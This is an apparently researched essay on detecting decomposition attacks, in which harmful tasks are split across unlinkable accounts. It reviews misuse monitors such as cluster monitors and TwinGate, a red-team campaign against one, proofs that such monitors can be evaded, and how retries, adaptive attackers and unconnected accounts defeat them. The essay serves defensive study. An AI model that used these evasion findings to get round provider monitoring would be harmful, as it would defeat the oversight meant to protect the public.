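A provider that cannot tell which accounts share an operator can still search all its traffic for questions that could be parts of the same task, whoever sent them. This search needs no payment records or login times, and it could work even on accounts that have asked only one question.

### When all the pieces are in one conversation

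Grouping requests is easiest when the attacker sends every piece in a single conversation, because the provider already knows which requests belong together. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a monitor for this case in 2025. After each new request, a language model rereads the conversation and estimates how likely the user is to have a harmful goal. The team also built DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks divided into steps that look harmless.

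Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested Chen's prompts. They had a Gemma model turn 582 harmful and 583 innocent tasks from DecomposedHarm into full transcripts of an agent at work, including tool results. Two of Chen's prompts flagged 94% and 95% of the harmful transcripts and no more than 10% of the innocent ones.

In those figures, a flag at any point in the transcript counts as a detection. Pramod and his co-authors also marked a window in each harmful transcript that starts at the agent's first harmful commitment and ends at the action that achieves the goal. With the same two prompts, the first flag fell inside that window in only 14% and 26% of harmful transcripts. The best monitor in the benchmark reached 50%.

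Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Many of these fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one of the 21 that the researchers inspected came before anything harmful had appeared. A monitor that reacts to how a task begins will also stop innocent people whose tasks begin the same way.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to find the earliest turn at which an answer, added to everything the user has already received, would be enough to do harm. This suits a split task well, because the harm comes from having the whole set of answers. But the monitor needs the whole conversation to track what the user has received. Pramod and colleagues tested only monitors that read a single transcript, so their benchmark can't show how well any of these methods would work across accounts.

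### Why not let a model read everything?

Current models can read very long documents, so a provider might join many sessions together and ask a model to find the attack. Azarafrooz (2026) tried this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* on 26 attacks and 28 innocent workloads, each spread over a few dozen sessions. Azarafrooz, who works at the company Intrinsec AI, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reader throughout.

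Claude read the sessions one at a time, then the whole log, then up to 50 entries that a ranking program had picked as the most surprising. Another model then rewrote the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work, and Claude tried again. Half of the innocent workloads (14) were deliberately confusing, and the last column shows how many of these caused a false alarm.

| What Claude read | Original attacks found | Disguised attacks found | False alarms on confusing innocent workloads |
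|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The whole log always fitted within the model's limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures. When Claude read the full log, it found five of the 12 disguised attacks that it could not recognise in any single session. But it missed six that it had recognised from one session alone, apparently because so much ordinary work surrounded the few suspicious messages.

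The test was small and used only one family of models. It was also easier than the real problem, because Azarafrooz had already put the right sessions in each log, whereas a provider would have to pick them out from everyone's traffic. Still, the models caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms when they read the selection instead of the full log. This suggests that a provider should put at least as much effort into choosing what a model reads as into choosing the model.

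### Adding up faint suspicion

The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built makes such a selection from all accounts while requests are still arriving. It handles each request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the same text into an embedding, also called a vector.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if even the nearest is too different.
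4. The cluster stores the request with its score, discards duplicates and ranks its contents by suspicion.
5. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the new request beside the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then decides whether to refuse the request.

The third step keeps the system fast because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. Comparing every new request with every earlier conversation would take too long.

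The fifth step lets several weak signals trigger a review. The system checks whether the highest scores in the cluster add up to a threshold, and it also requires several entries to each exceed a minimum. Suppose a provider refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and reviews a cluster when its top three scores are each at least 0.4 and add up to at least 1.5. Requests from three accounts score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. None is close to being refused, but because they total 1.6, the system sends them to the language model together.

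This monitor would probably miss the robot hobbyist. Questions about batteries, motors and sensors would score close to zero, and the monitor might put them in three separate clusters because their subjects differ. The design assumes that the parts of an attack will show some recognisable sign of its objective. That assumption is reasonable for hacking, where several steps may involve the same program or file, but weaker for a project that draws on unrelated fields.

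A better score in the first step would help against some attacks, but not those made up of individually harmless questions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier trained to read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. When set to flag at most 5% of innocent agent transcripts, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. When it ran on an extra processor, it reduced the service's output by only 0.6%.

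### How much the clusters helped

Brown's team tested the monitor by hiding their distributed hacking attacks among records of agents doing programming and web tasks. They counted a campaign, meaning all the conversations that serve one attack, as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false-positive rate was the share of innocent conversations in which the monitor refused any request.

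| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 innocent conversations for every attack conversation, clustering raised the share of campaigns caught from 55% to 65.8% without interrupting any more innocent conversations. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor had to interrupt about twice as many innocent conversations as the cluster monitor. The cluster monitor also caught attacks after about 30% fewer attacker turns.

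These are real improvements, but the attacker may have collected several useful answers before the first refusal. A rate of 1.47% also means many interruptions on a busy service. It would interrupt about 400 conversations in a stream of 27,200 innocent ones, like one the researchers describe.

The false-positive rate may also be too optimistic. Brown's team treated all exploit exercises in the test as forbidden, although students and security professionals do them for good reasons. Most of the innocent conversations concerned ordinary software and web tasks. The results therefore give little indication of how often the monitor would interrupt legitimate security work, where mistakes are most likely.

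Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows but persists as innocent traffic becomes very large. In the table, catching about 85% of campaigns meant interrupting roughly 3% of innocent conversations when there were ten for each attack conversation, and 4.3% when there were a hundred. A large provider probably has far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each attack conversation, and every additional one increases the chance that something innocent but faintly suspicious will join a cluster.

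Speed was less of a problem. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor, because they never reached the language model that reads across accounts. The rest had to wait for that model.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They knew how it worked and could watch its scores and clusters as they tested it. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs.

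Brown's team found two main weaknesses in the monitor. The parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster for so long that they caused false alarms. The team changed the monitor so that it draws on a group of related clusters and shows the language model only the most suspicious entries, without duplicates.

In the exercise, the monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to find, because attackers kept reusing versions of the same prompt under new user IDs. As related activity built up across sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a request. Within a single conversation, more activity raised that likelihood only at first.

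This is encouraging, but six people making 100,000 attempts are bound to repeat themselves. An attack that needs only a few requests leaves much less evidence. Brown's team say that their monitor does not solve distributed misuse, and that a determined attacker can still complete part of a task.

### TwinGate

Brown's monitor still has a record of which session each request came from. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider has no reliable information about senders. Their system judges each request by its text and the text of all earlier requests.

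TwinGate uses two encoders, models that turn text into vectors. One is a standard encoder that captures the literal meaning of a request. Sun's team trained the other on thousands of harmful aims, each divided into pieces, so that pieces of the same aim would get similar vectors even if they concerned different subjects. For each harmful piece i, training reduces this quantity:

loss = − average over p of log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) ]

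Here zᵢ is the vector for the piece, p runs through the other pieces of the same aim, and j runs through all the other requests in the training batch. The product zᵢ·zₚ is large when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest matches matter. The loss falls when a piece's vector moves towards those of its partners and away from the rest.

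Innocent requests appear only in the sum in the denominator, so training pushes harmful pieces away from them but never pulls innocent requests towards one another. When the researchers also tried pulling the parts of innocent tasks together, performance collapsed. They also included each harmful request in its original, undivided form. Two pieces with nothing obvious in common may both resemble the original request, so training can draw them together through it.

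When a new request arrives, the standard encoder checks whether anyone has asked almost the same thing before. If so, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, the trained encoder looks for the earlier request with the most similar purpose. TwinGate blocks the new request if the match is close enough and allows it if not. It then stores the request for future comparisons.

The first piece of an attack gets through because there is no earlier piece for it to match. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so an attacker would typically have one or two answers by then. When Sun's team tried waiting for more evidence, the share of harmful aims caught fell from 77% with one matching request required to 73% with two and 51% with three.

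TwinGate blocked at least one of the component requests for more than 76% of the harmful aims that were absent from its training data. It wrongly flagged fewer than one in 500 innocent requests. The researchers also tried a version of Chen's monitor on the same mixed traffic, and it flagged more than 10% of innocent requests. That monitor relies on recent history, which makes sense for one person's conversation, but the history here came from many people.

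TwinGate's rate is per request, so it can't be compared directly with the much higher 1.47% for Brown's monitor, which is per conversation. If a conversation contains ten requests and mistakes are independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would interrupt about 2% of conversations. The two teams also used different attacks and innocent traffic, so the results don't show which monitor is better.

TwinGate is fast. It needs no large language model, and it handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors. One processor could store six million past requests, about an hour's worth at that speed. TwinGate therefore merges similar old requests, and in tests its accuracy fell only a little when it had room for just a quarter of the traffic.

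TwinGate also resisted attackers who tried to adapt. An automated attack succeeded about 99% of the time against an undefended model but 9% of the time against TwinGate, or 18% when the attacker had a complete copy of the trained encoder. As in Brown's exercise, repetition helped the defender, because every failed attempt stayed in memory and made the next one easier to recognise.

### How one stranger's question can block another's

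A weakness of TwinGate's rules is that an earlier request can trigger a block even if it didn't look suspicious and TwinGate allowed it. Suppose TwinGate has been trained to recognise that questions about batteries and motors can both belong to the forbidden robot. A cyclist asks about batteries and gets an answer. An hour later, somebody repairing a washing machine asks about motors, and TwinGate blocks the question because of what the cyclist asked.

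The mistake may then spread, because TwinGate repeats its earlier decision when anyone later asks nearly the same motor question. Sun's team added this copying to protect people who ask common, innocent questions, but it protects them only if the first decision was right.

The published false-positive rate can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because the researchers removed near-duplicates from their test data, and on a real service many people ask the same things. Their innocent traffic included ordinary tasks divided by the same models that divided the harmful ones, which is a sensible precaution against a monitor that merely recognises a model's writing style. But this doesn't test how the monitor treats innocent people who want the same information an attacker needs.

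### Same topic or same purpose?

Liao and colleagues illustrate the difference between topic and purpose with someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets. The seller might ask about ticket security features, printing images at home, taking photos for online listings, and resale websites. An ordinary embedding model may place the printing question closer to a parent's question about holiday photos than to the seller's other three questions.

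Liao's team trained a small embedding model on pairs of questions from the same task, using questions from other tasks as contrasts. Unlike TwinGate, their model also learns to group the parts of innocent tasks. It only retrieves questions, and a separate language model assesses harm.

In a test on new tasks, the trained model's ten closest results included on average 77% of the other questions from the same task, up from 69% before the training. A general-purpose model more than 25 times larger found 72%. When another model had reworded the questions, the trained model found 65%, the untrained one 53% and the larger one 59%. The training clearly helped, but questions with a common purpose often share a topic anyway, which helps explain the untrained model's 69%.

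The researchers then hid the questions among 50,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The closest result still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. The figure fell to 77.2% when, for every question, they added five that looked similar but belonged to other tasks. Adding questions from 24 more tasks barely changed it.

So the amount of unrelated traffic matters less than the number of look-alike requests, though a service with millions of users has plenty of both. Adding extra questions also reduced accuracy much more for harmful tasks than for innocent ones. With all the extra questions included, the models that Liao's team compared ranked a question from the right task first for only 51% to 62% of the harmful questions, but for 88% to 96% of the innocent ones.

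After related questions are retrieved, a model must still judge whether they point to a harmful task. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 49.5% of the questions from harmful tasks when it judged each reworded question alongside one retrieved question, and 76.5% when it saw five. About 91% of its alarms were correct, but a larger share would be false in real traffic, where harmful tasks would be much less common than in this test.

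Liao's team also replaced the search results with five questions that actually came from the same task. Llama then recognised 77.5%, barely more than before. A language model can therefore be given several questions from the same task and still fail to work out what they are for.

### What a match shows

All three systems that search across traffic look for requests that could serve one task. None tests whether one person sent the requests or whether anyone has combined the answers.

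The language model in Brown's monitor is instructed to treat related steps across several sessions as stronger evidence of misuse than repetition in a single session. This makes sense if the provider expects an attacker to spread out the work, but several unrelated people would also produce several sessions. If three students attempt the same security exercise from separate accounts and get stuck at different points, their questions may look like parts of one attack.

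Better matching won't remove this ambiguity, because the students' questions do fit together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues retested adapted versions of TwinGate and Brown's monitor using matched controls, which are innocent requests for the same capability as one step of an attack. Neither system stopped any attacks within the limits set on false alarms.

Liao's team present their system as a way to choose cases for further review, and a match alone can't justify more than that. An investigator can use a match to decide which accounts to compare, and might then find evidence that connects them, such as a shared payment card.

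## What can no monitor infer from the requests alone?

Suppose a monitor has correctly worked out that the answers to three accounts' questions, about batteries, motors and sensors, would together be enough to build the forbidden robot. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that the monitor still cannot tell from the requests alone whether anyone will combine the answers. They also calculate how many innocent requests a provider would have to refuse in order to stop the attack without knowing this.

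### Two worlds with the same record

The proof compares two worlds. In one, the hobbyist controls all three accounts and collects all three answers. In the other, the accounts belong to a cyclist, someone repairing a washing machine and someone with a faulty thermostat, and the three never meet. Everything the provider can observe is the same in both worlds: the words, order and timing of the requests, the account details, and any links it has found between accounts.

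The same monitor, run in both worlds, receives the same battery question and so makes the same decision. When the motor question arrives, the question and the history are again the same, so the decision is too, and this continues to the end of the record. This also holds for a monitor that decides partly at random, because we can give it the same random numbers in both worlds.

The same three questions could be part of an attack, or the one about the motor could come from a hobbyist building a robot. If the monitor allows all three, it helps the hobbyist but would also let an attack go ahead. If it blocks the motor question, it would stop an attack but also turn away an innocent hobbyist. The provider cannot tell from its records which case occurred.

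The two-worlds argument rules out certainty but still allows a good guess, because two worlds can produce the same record without being equally likely. If three new accounts all mention an unusual part number that nobody else has ever mentioned, it is possible but unlikely that they belong to three strangers, and a provider could reasonably act on that. Sun and colleagues accept that wording, timing and account details can reveal something about who combines the answers.

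The calculations below of the burden that protection imposes rely on a stronger assumption, called role exchangeability, except where innocent users' accounts set those users apart. Under this assumption, one of the requests for a given capability comes from the attacker, and each is equally likely to be that one, given everything the provider can observe.

### Why a better classifier doesn't help

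A classifier calculates its score from the request, so the same request gets the same score no matter who combines the answers. The same goes for embeddings, the model's activations, a draft of the answer, and even a monitor that keeps retraining itself on the traffic. Sun's team prove that no signal computed from the record can add information about who combines the answers.

Checking a draft answer can still help, because the provider may be able to make it less useful to an attacker. But an innocent person who asked the same question would get the same weakened answer.

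The researchers wanted limits that would also hold for future monitors, so they analysed an ideal one. It has the complete history, unlimited computing power and a correct label for every link between accounts that the provider can observe. It can also be given a list of the capability each request provides and the capabilities that complete each forbidden task. A monitor with less information can't do better. Real monitors have much less information, and as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can list every harmful aim in advance.

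The argument holds only if the attacker has accounts that the provider can't connect, combines the answers where the provider can't observe it, and never collects the whole set in a single account. The provider must also lack independent evidence, such as a verified identity or a trustworthy record of what happened to an answer after it left the service. With such evidence, the provider's records might differ between the two worlds.

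### The price of stopping an attack

A monitor that can't tell which request is the attacker's can still stop the attack by refusing everyone who asks for one of the pieces. This wrongs the people who sent matched controls, which are innocent requests for the same capability.

Suppose ten innocent people ask the battery question, four ask the motor question and twenty-five ask the sensor question. The hobbyist asks each question once and needs all three answers to build the robot, so the monitor has to withhold only one. Refusing all five motor questions stops the hobbyist and denies an answer to four innocent people, fewer than refusing either of the other questions would. If four is too many, the monitor can toss a coin and refuse the motor questions only on heads. It then refuses two innocent people on average, but the hobbyist succeeds half the time.

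Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better than this under role exchangeability. If the attacker follows a fixed plan and tries each piece once, the lowest possible attack success rate is:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched controls that the monitor blocks during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to block to stop every forbidden task. Each task adds to D the number of matched controls for whichever of its pieces has the fewest. In the robot example, D is 4, so blocking two people on average gives a success rate of 50%. When there are several tasks, the formula gives the success rate for the least protected one.

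The paper's simplest case has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces, with one matched control for each piece. The monitor therefore has to block at least one matched control to stop each task, so D is 91. To reduce attack success to zero, it has to block 91 of the 365 matched controls, or 24.93%. If the provider is willing to block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and the attacker succeeds 96% of the time.

Extra innocent traffic doesn't change these percentages if every piece becomes more popular by the same factor. Uneven popularity helps the provider, because it can block the least popular piece of each task. In the larger set of 11,393 matched controls the researchers built, each piece had between 10 and 53 controls. The smallest counts for the 91 tasks add up to 1,998, so reducing attack success to zero means blocking 17.54% of the matched controls.

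A monitor can also refuse fewer legitimate requests when harmful tasks have pieces in common, since one refusal can then block several tasks. When Sun's team made 80% of the pieces shared, stopping every harmful task still meant refusing 13.41% of legitimate requests for these capabilities, down from 17.54%.

### New customers and regular ones

Those estimates assume that the attacker's accounts look no different from innocent ones, but often they would look different. The hobbyist's second account is new, unlike that of an engineering firm that has asked about motors every week for a year. A monitor can use this difference by choosing one piece of each task and refusing the first request for that piece from any account or group of linked accounts without a history.

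If all the innocent requests for a piece come from one stable group, the rule wrongly refuses only the first of them. Across the 91 tasks, that is 91 refusals out of 11,393, or about 0.80%, and the rule stops every attacker who arrives through new accounts and tries once. If every innocent request comes from a new account instead, the rule refuses all the requests for the chosen pieces, and the rate of wrong refusals goes back up to 17.54%. The requests are the same in both cases, and only the grouping of the innocent users differs.

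Real customers presumably fall somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues generated 800 random groupings and let the monitor block 1% of matched controls in each. The median attack success rate was 80%. The rate was about 36% at the 5th percentile, where the grouping favoured the monitor, and 91% at the 95th, where it favoured the attacker.

A provider can't use these figures to estimate how much extra caution would disrupt its own legitimate users, because the groupings were invented. But it could check what share of its legitimate requests for a sensitive capability come from established accounts. If nearly all of them do, treating new accounts with more caution would disrupt few legitimate requests overall, although newcomers would bear all of the disruption.

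### What a second attempt changes

Refusing a request for a piece of a harmful task once works only if the attacker then gives up. Innocent people often ask again after a refusal, so a repeated request is not good evidence of an attack. To keep the piece from an attacker who tries again, the monitor has to refuse every request for it, including repeated requests from innocent people.

Let R be the number of attempts at each piece. Let β be the share of matched controls that the monitor blocks, counting repeats, and let d be the smallest share of innocent users it would have to shut out completely to stop every task. The lowest possible attack success rate is now:

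attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]))

With one attempt, this is the earlier formula written in shares instead of numbers. When β is small, the part in square brackets is close to R. The same limit on refusals then gives about half as much protection against two attempts as against one, and about a sixteenth as much against sixteen.

In the grouping most favourable to the provider, d is 0.80%. If the provider accepts a β of 1%, the monitor can stop every attack that gets one attempt. The attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92% of the time with sixteen.

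Much of this rise comes from the way the formula counts harm, because an innocent person whom the monitor refuses sixteen times counts sixteen times. Sun's team also give a version that counts each person once, and only if the person never gets an answer:

attack success = max(0, 1 − f/d)

Here f is the share of innocent users who never get an answer, and the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. At sixteen attempts, the monitor that lets 92% of attacks succeed permanently shuts out only about 0.06% of innocent users. By the same formula, a monitor that permanently shut out 0.80% could stop every attack.

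A provider can still protect against repeated attempts, but not by briefly refusing newcomers and then letting them through. It has to turn some innocent users away permanently. If innocent users mostly arrive through new accounts, that means turning away 17.54% of them instead of 0.80%.

Refusals also give the attacker information. Suppose a monitor allows each piece half the time, and a task has four pieces, about the average in the study. An attacker who tries each piece once gets all four about 6% of the time. With five attempts at each, this rises to 88% if the attempts are independent. The monitor can avoid this only by refusing at least one piece every time, whoever asks for it.

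The provider learns much less than the attacker from the same exchange, because it can't tell whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an innocent person. In the paper's simulations, an attacker that adjusted to the monitor's decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that used a fixed approach.

### Ten policies and one impossible reference

Sun and colleagues then tested policies on tasks whose results a program could check. They started with 500 invented programming tasks related to hacking and ran them only in a closed environment. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it when asked to do the whole thing, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and a guarded service supplied pieces that worked both separately and together. Of the 491 tasks that went through the full procedure, 262 qualified.

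The researchers made matched controls by having language models rewrite each piece as a request from an innocent user, varying the language, organisation and setting. They kept a rewrite only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The main set contains the 91 tasks that had at least ten matched controls for every piece.

The researchers also rotated the attacker's role among the requests for each piece, leaving the text and order unchanged. A monitor therefore couldn't succeed just by spotting odd wording in the original attack requests.

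A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of ordinary chatbot requests. The table shows how some of the ten policies performed on 21 test tasks when the attacker had one attempt. The last row is not one of the ten and is included for reference.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched controls blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
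| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Brown's cluster monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model that reads a running summary of the traffic | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Running list of the capabilities already released | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition of capabilities, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Reference: knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

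The best policy within both caps still let 97.6% of the attacks succeed. A policy that recognized capabilities perfectly stopped every attack, but only because it treated all users as one party and refused any request that would complete a task for that party. When the same policy kept a separate record for each visible group, and the attacker spread the pieces over unconnected accounts, it blocked no innocent requests and stopped no attacks.

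Part of the 22.3% arises because a live monitor has to refuse a request before it knows what will come later. Someone who knew all the traffic in advance could choose the refusals that stop every attack while blocking the fewest of the same matched controls, about 17%.

The reference policy in the last row uses information about who will combine the answers, so it can block just the request that would complete an attacker's task. No provider has this information. Without it, even a policy that perfectly recognises what each request provides has to refuse more than a fifth of the innocent requests.

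Another test used eleven families of tasks that the researchers had excluded from the monitors' training. When matched controls were most plentiful, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and every attack succeed by the second. In a separate test with one attempt, the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight, and the lowest attack success rate within the 1% cap on matched controls was still 96.3%.

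Some monitors did better under easier conditions. When each attack request had only one matched control, two of them reduced the attacks' first-attempt success rate to 40% and 65%, but within five attempts it rose to 84% and 100%. In another test, meant to check that the benchmark could detect a good defence, one policy stopped every attack on the first attempt, but a single retry raised the attacks' success rate to 99%.

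### How far to trust the retests

The results for TwinGate and Brown's monitor deserve less trust than the proofs. Every matched control began with the same 162 characters, followed by a long description of the setting. The monitors that used a language model as judge read only the first 400 characters of each request, so they missed the part that asked for something in all but three of the 2,491 matched controls in the main test. The adapted TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request.

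Sun's team found these faults and checked how much they mattered. When the team removed the shared opening and the description, the monitors' scores barely differed, if at all, between the original attack requests and the matched controls. A repaired TwinGate still blocked nothing within the two caps. But the success rates in the table come from the original set-up, and all the language-model judges used the same small model. Brown's monitor might well do better in a fairer test, though it couldn't beat the limit for the ideal monitor.

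The experiment rotated roles, so each text took a turn as the attacker's request while the monitor's decision about it stayed the same. A monitor was therefore almost certain to block attack requests and matched controls at similar rates. Across 1,381 threshold settings, the median ratio between the two rates was 1.03. The experiment measures what happens when an attacker's requests look like everyone else's, but it can't show how often this is true of real attackers.

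### Why the same kind of monitor did well elsewhere

The cluster monitor did much better in the original tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues than in the retest. Apart from the retest's faults, the most important difference is that the innocent traffic in the original tests was mostly unrelated to hacking, so a monitor could do well just by recognising hacking.

The adapted monitor could still tell hacking-related requests from ordinary ones. When Sun's team compared a request for one of the hacking-related capabilities with an ordinary chatbot request, the monitor scored the hacking-related one as more suspicious 97% of the time. It failed only when comparing two requests for the same capability. Both results can be right, because a provider can become good at finding sensitive requests without learning which of them belong to an attack.

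TwinGate's earlier success has a similar explanation. Sun, Li and colleagues removed any innocent request that a safety classifier had flagged, which was a sensible way to keep harmful requests out of the innocent data. But this would also have removed honest questions from people such as security researchers, whose questions are the most likely to resemble an attacker's.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used a harder comparison in their work on single accounts. Their innocent prompts were pieces of permitted questions from a dataset about dangerous subjects, which made them closer to matched controls. Their stateful monitor still did well, but it relied on a record of which prompts came from the same user.

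Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found both outcomes in one study. Khilar hid simulated distillation campaigns of 50 accounts among real conversations from WildChat, treating each network address as an account. The monitors looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual in the same way. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, three versions caught between 86% and 100% of the campaigns that used questions from a mathematics dataset, and raised false alarms in about 2% of the samples without a campaign.

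Khilar then simulated an innocent team testing the model on mathematics problems from ten accounts. The team set off the three monitors almost exactly as often as the distillers did. The monitors had been detecting a coordinated change of subject, which is much less useful when innocent users often coordinate too. The test also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because the campaign controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each sample.

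A short proof in the same paper shows how much depends on the innocent groups. Suppose a group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. Then:

chance of catching the campaign in a given week ≤ α/π

If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks and such a group appears in 10% of weeks, no monitor can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. If such a group appears in only 1% of weeks, the formula sets no limit.

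The limit may matter most for a campaign like the one in which Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude. If the forwarded questions follow the same patterns as those of ordinary users, a monitor that reads only questions cannot tell the two apart. Khilar did not simulate this case, and forwarded traffic might differ in other ways, such as by mixing many people's conversations in one account.

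### How common are matched controls in real traffic?

How much these limits matter in practice depends on how often innocent people ask for the same things as attackers. The experiments by Sun and colleagues can't be used to estimate that. Language models wrote the matched controls, and the main set left out tasks that had too few of them. All the tasks were synthetic programming exercises, and the researchers had no data on which real accounts share an operator or combine their answers. They present their results as holding under stated conditions and don't estimate how common those conditions are.

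A monitor has to withhold only one piece to block a task, so the popularity of the rarest piece matters more than that of the average piece. This is why D counts only the piece with the fewest matched controls. If nobody else ever needs the robot's most specialised component, the provider can refuse that request without wronging anyone, even if many cyclists ask about batteries. The provider would have to know that the component belongs to a forbidden task, and there may be other ways to divide the task. Still, the limits apply only when every necessary piece also has innocent users.

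In cybersecurity, many pieces of a split harmful task probably look like requests that innocent users also make. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warns that the company's monitoring may affect developers and security professionals who do legitimate work. This confirms that innocent requests can look suspicious, but the document gives no figure for how many do.

Studies of repeated prompts give a rough idea of how many matched controls a request might have. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examined 13,197 WildChat prompts and found that 5.8% were exact duplicates, or 31.3% under a looser comparison. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many repeated or very similar prompts, both within a month and between months, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In 14.4 million searches by AI agents, *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) found that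 most distinct queries were rare and a small number came up often. A common piece of a task may therefore have many matched controls, while an unusual piece may have hardly any.

Repeated wording is a poor measure of what people want. One person may send the same prompt several times, which creates duplicates without a second user. Two engineers may need the same code but describe it in different words, and a count of duplicates would miss that shared need.

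Khilar came somewhat closer by looking at subjects instead of wording. About 1.5% of the WildChat questions fell within the area of mathematics that the simulated distillers wanted, but only 0.25% of accounts belonged to users who concentrated on it. A shared subject is still much broader than a shared capability. A provider would have to take the pieces of attacks it has caught and search its own logs for innocent requests that the same answers would satisfy.

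If matched controls turn out to be rare, there will be few wrongful refusals in total, but a monitor will be no better at telling matched controls from attacks. In one of the test streams that Sun's team used, matched controls made up 0.061% of innocent requests. At that share, the policy with perfect recognition could stop every attack while blocking less than 0.02% of all innocent requests. It would still refuse about a quarter of the legitimate requests for those capabilities, and in cybersecurity many of those requests would come from people trying to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

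## How many innocent users would be flagged?

The number depends on how often a test is wrong and how many innocent cases the provider runs it on. How far anyone can trust a flag also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is to begin with. Bayes' rule combines these figures. For a test of whether two accounts share an operator, it gives:

P(same operator | match) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

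The base rate b is the share of all account pairs that have the same operator. The detection rate d is the share of those pairs that the test matches, and the false-positive rate f is the share of unrelated pairs that it matches. When b is tiny, even a very small f can produce more false matches than true ones.

### Half a trillion pairs

A provider with n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a billion still produces about 500 false links.

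Whether 500 false links is a lot depends on how many true links there are. Assume that 1,000 operators each run three accounts, like the robot hobbyist, and that nobody else has a second account. Three accounts form three pairs, so there are 3,000 true links, a base rate of six per billion pairs. If the test finds 90% of them, the provider gets 2,700 true links and 500 false ones, so 84% of its links are right. Even at one wrong match per million pairs, there would be 500,000 false links, and only about 0.5% of the provider's links would be right.

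Even showing that a test is accurate enough would be hard. To be 95% confident that it wrongly matches no more than one in a billion unrelated pairs, a researcher would need to run it on about three billion independent pairs known to be unrelated and get no false matches. About 77,500 accounts would supply that many pairs, but many pairs would share an account, so they would not all be independent. The researcher would also first have to establish that no two accounts shared an operator.

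One remedy is to compare fewer pairs. The CAMEO filters accepted only accounts connected through an IP address. Suppose the million accounts belong to 250,000 households of four, each with its own IP address. Each household has six pairs of accounts, so comparing only accounts that share an address reduces the total from 500 billion pairs to 1.5 million.

But the error rate will be higher for people who live together, because they resemble each other more than strangers do. They are often online on the same evenings and may share a laptop or a payment card. If the test wrongly matches one in a thousand pairs of housemates, it produces 1,500 false links, three times as many as the better test produced among all 500 billion pairs.

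Large networks add far more pairs of accounts than households do. A university with 20,000 accounts behind one address has about 200 million pairs, over 130 times as many as all the households combined. This is a good reason to exclude busy addresses, as Northcutt and colleagues did. But the exclusion would miss an operator who works from a university. Comparing accounts that share an address would also miss an operator who uses an unconnected address for each account.

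### How a café can join ninety people

Transitive closure, the merging of groups that have an account or address in common, brings some of those pairs back. For example, thirty customers of a café might each live with two other people. All ninety people have accounts, and the thirty customers have all used the café's Wi-Fi. If one shared address is enough to merge two groups, the thirty households become a single group with 4,005 pairs, only 90 of which live together.

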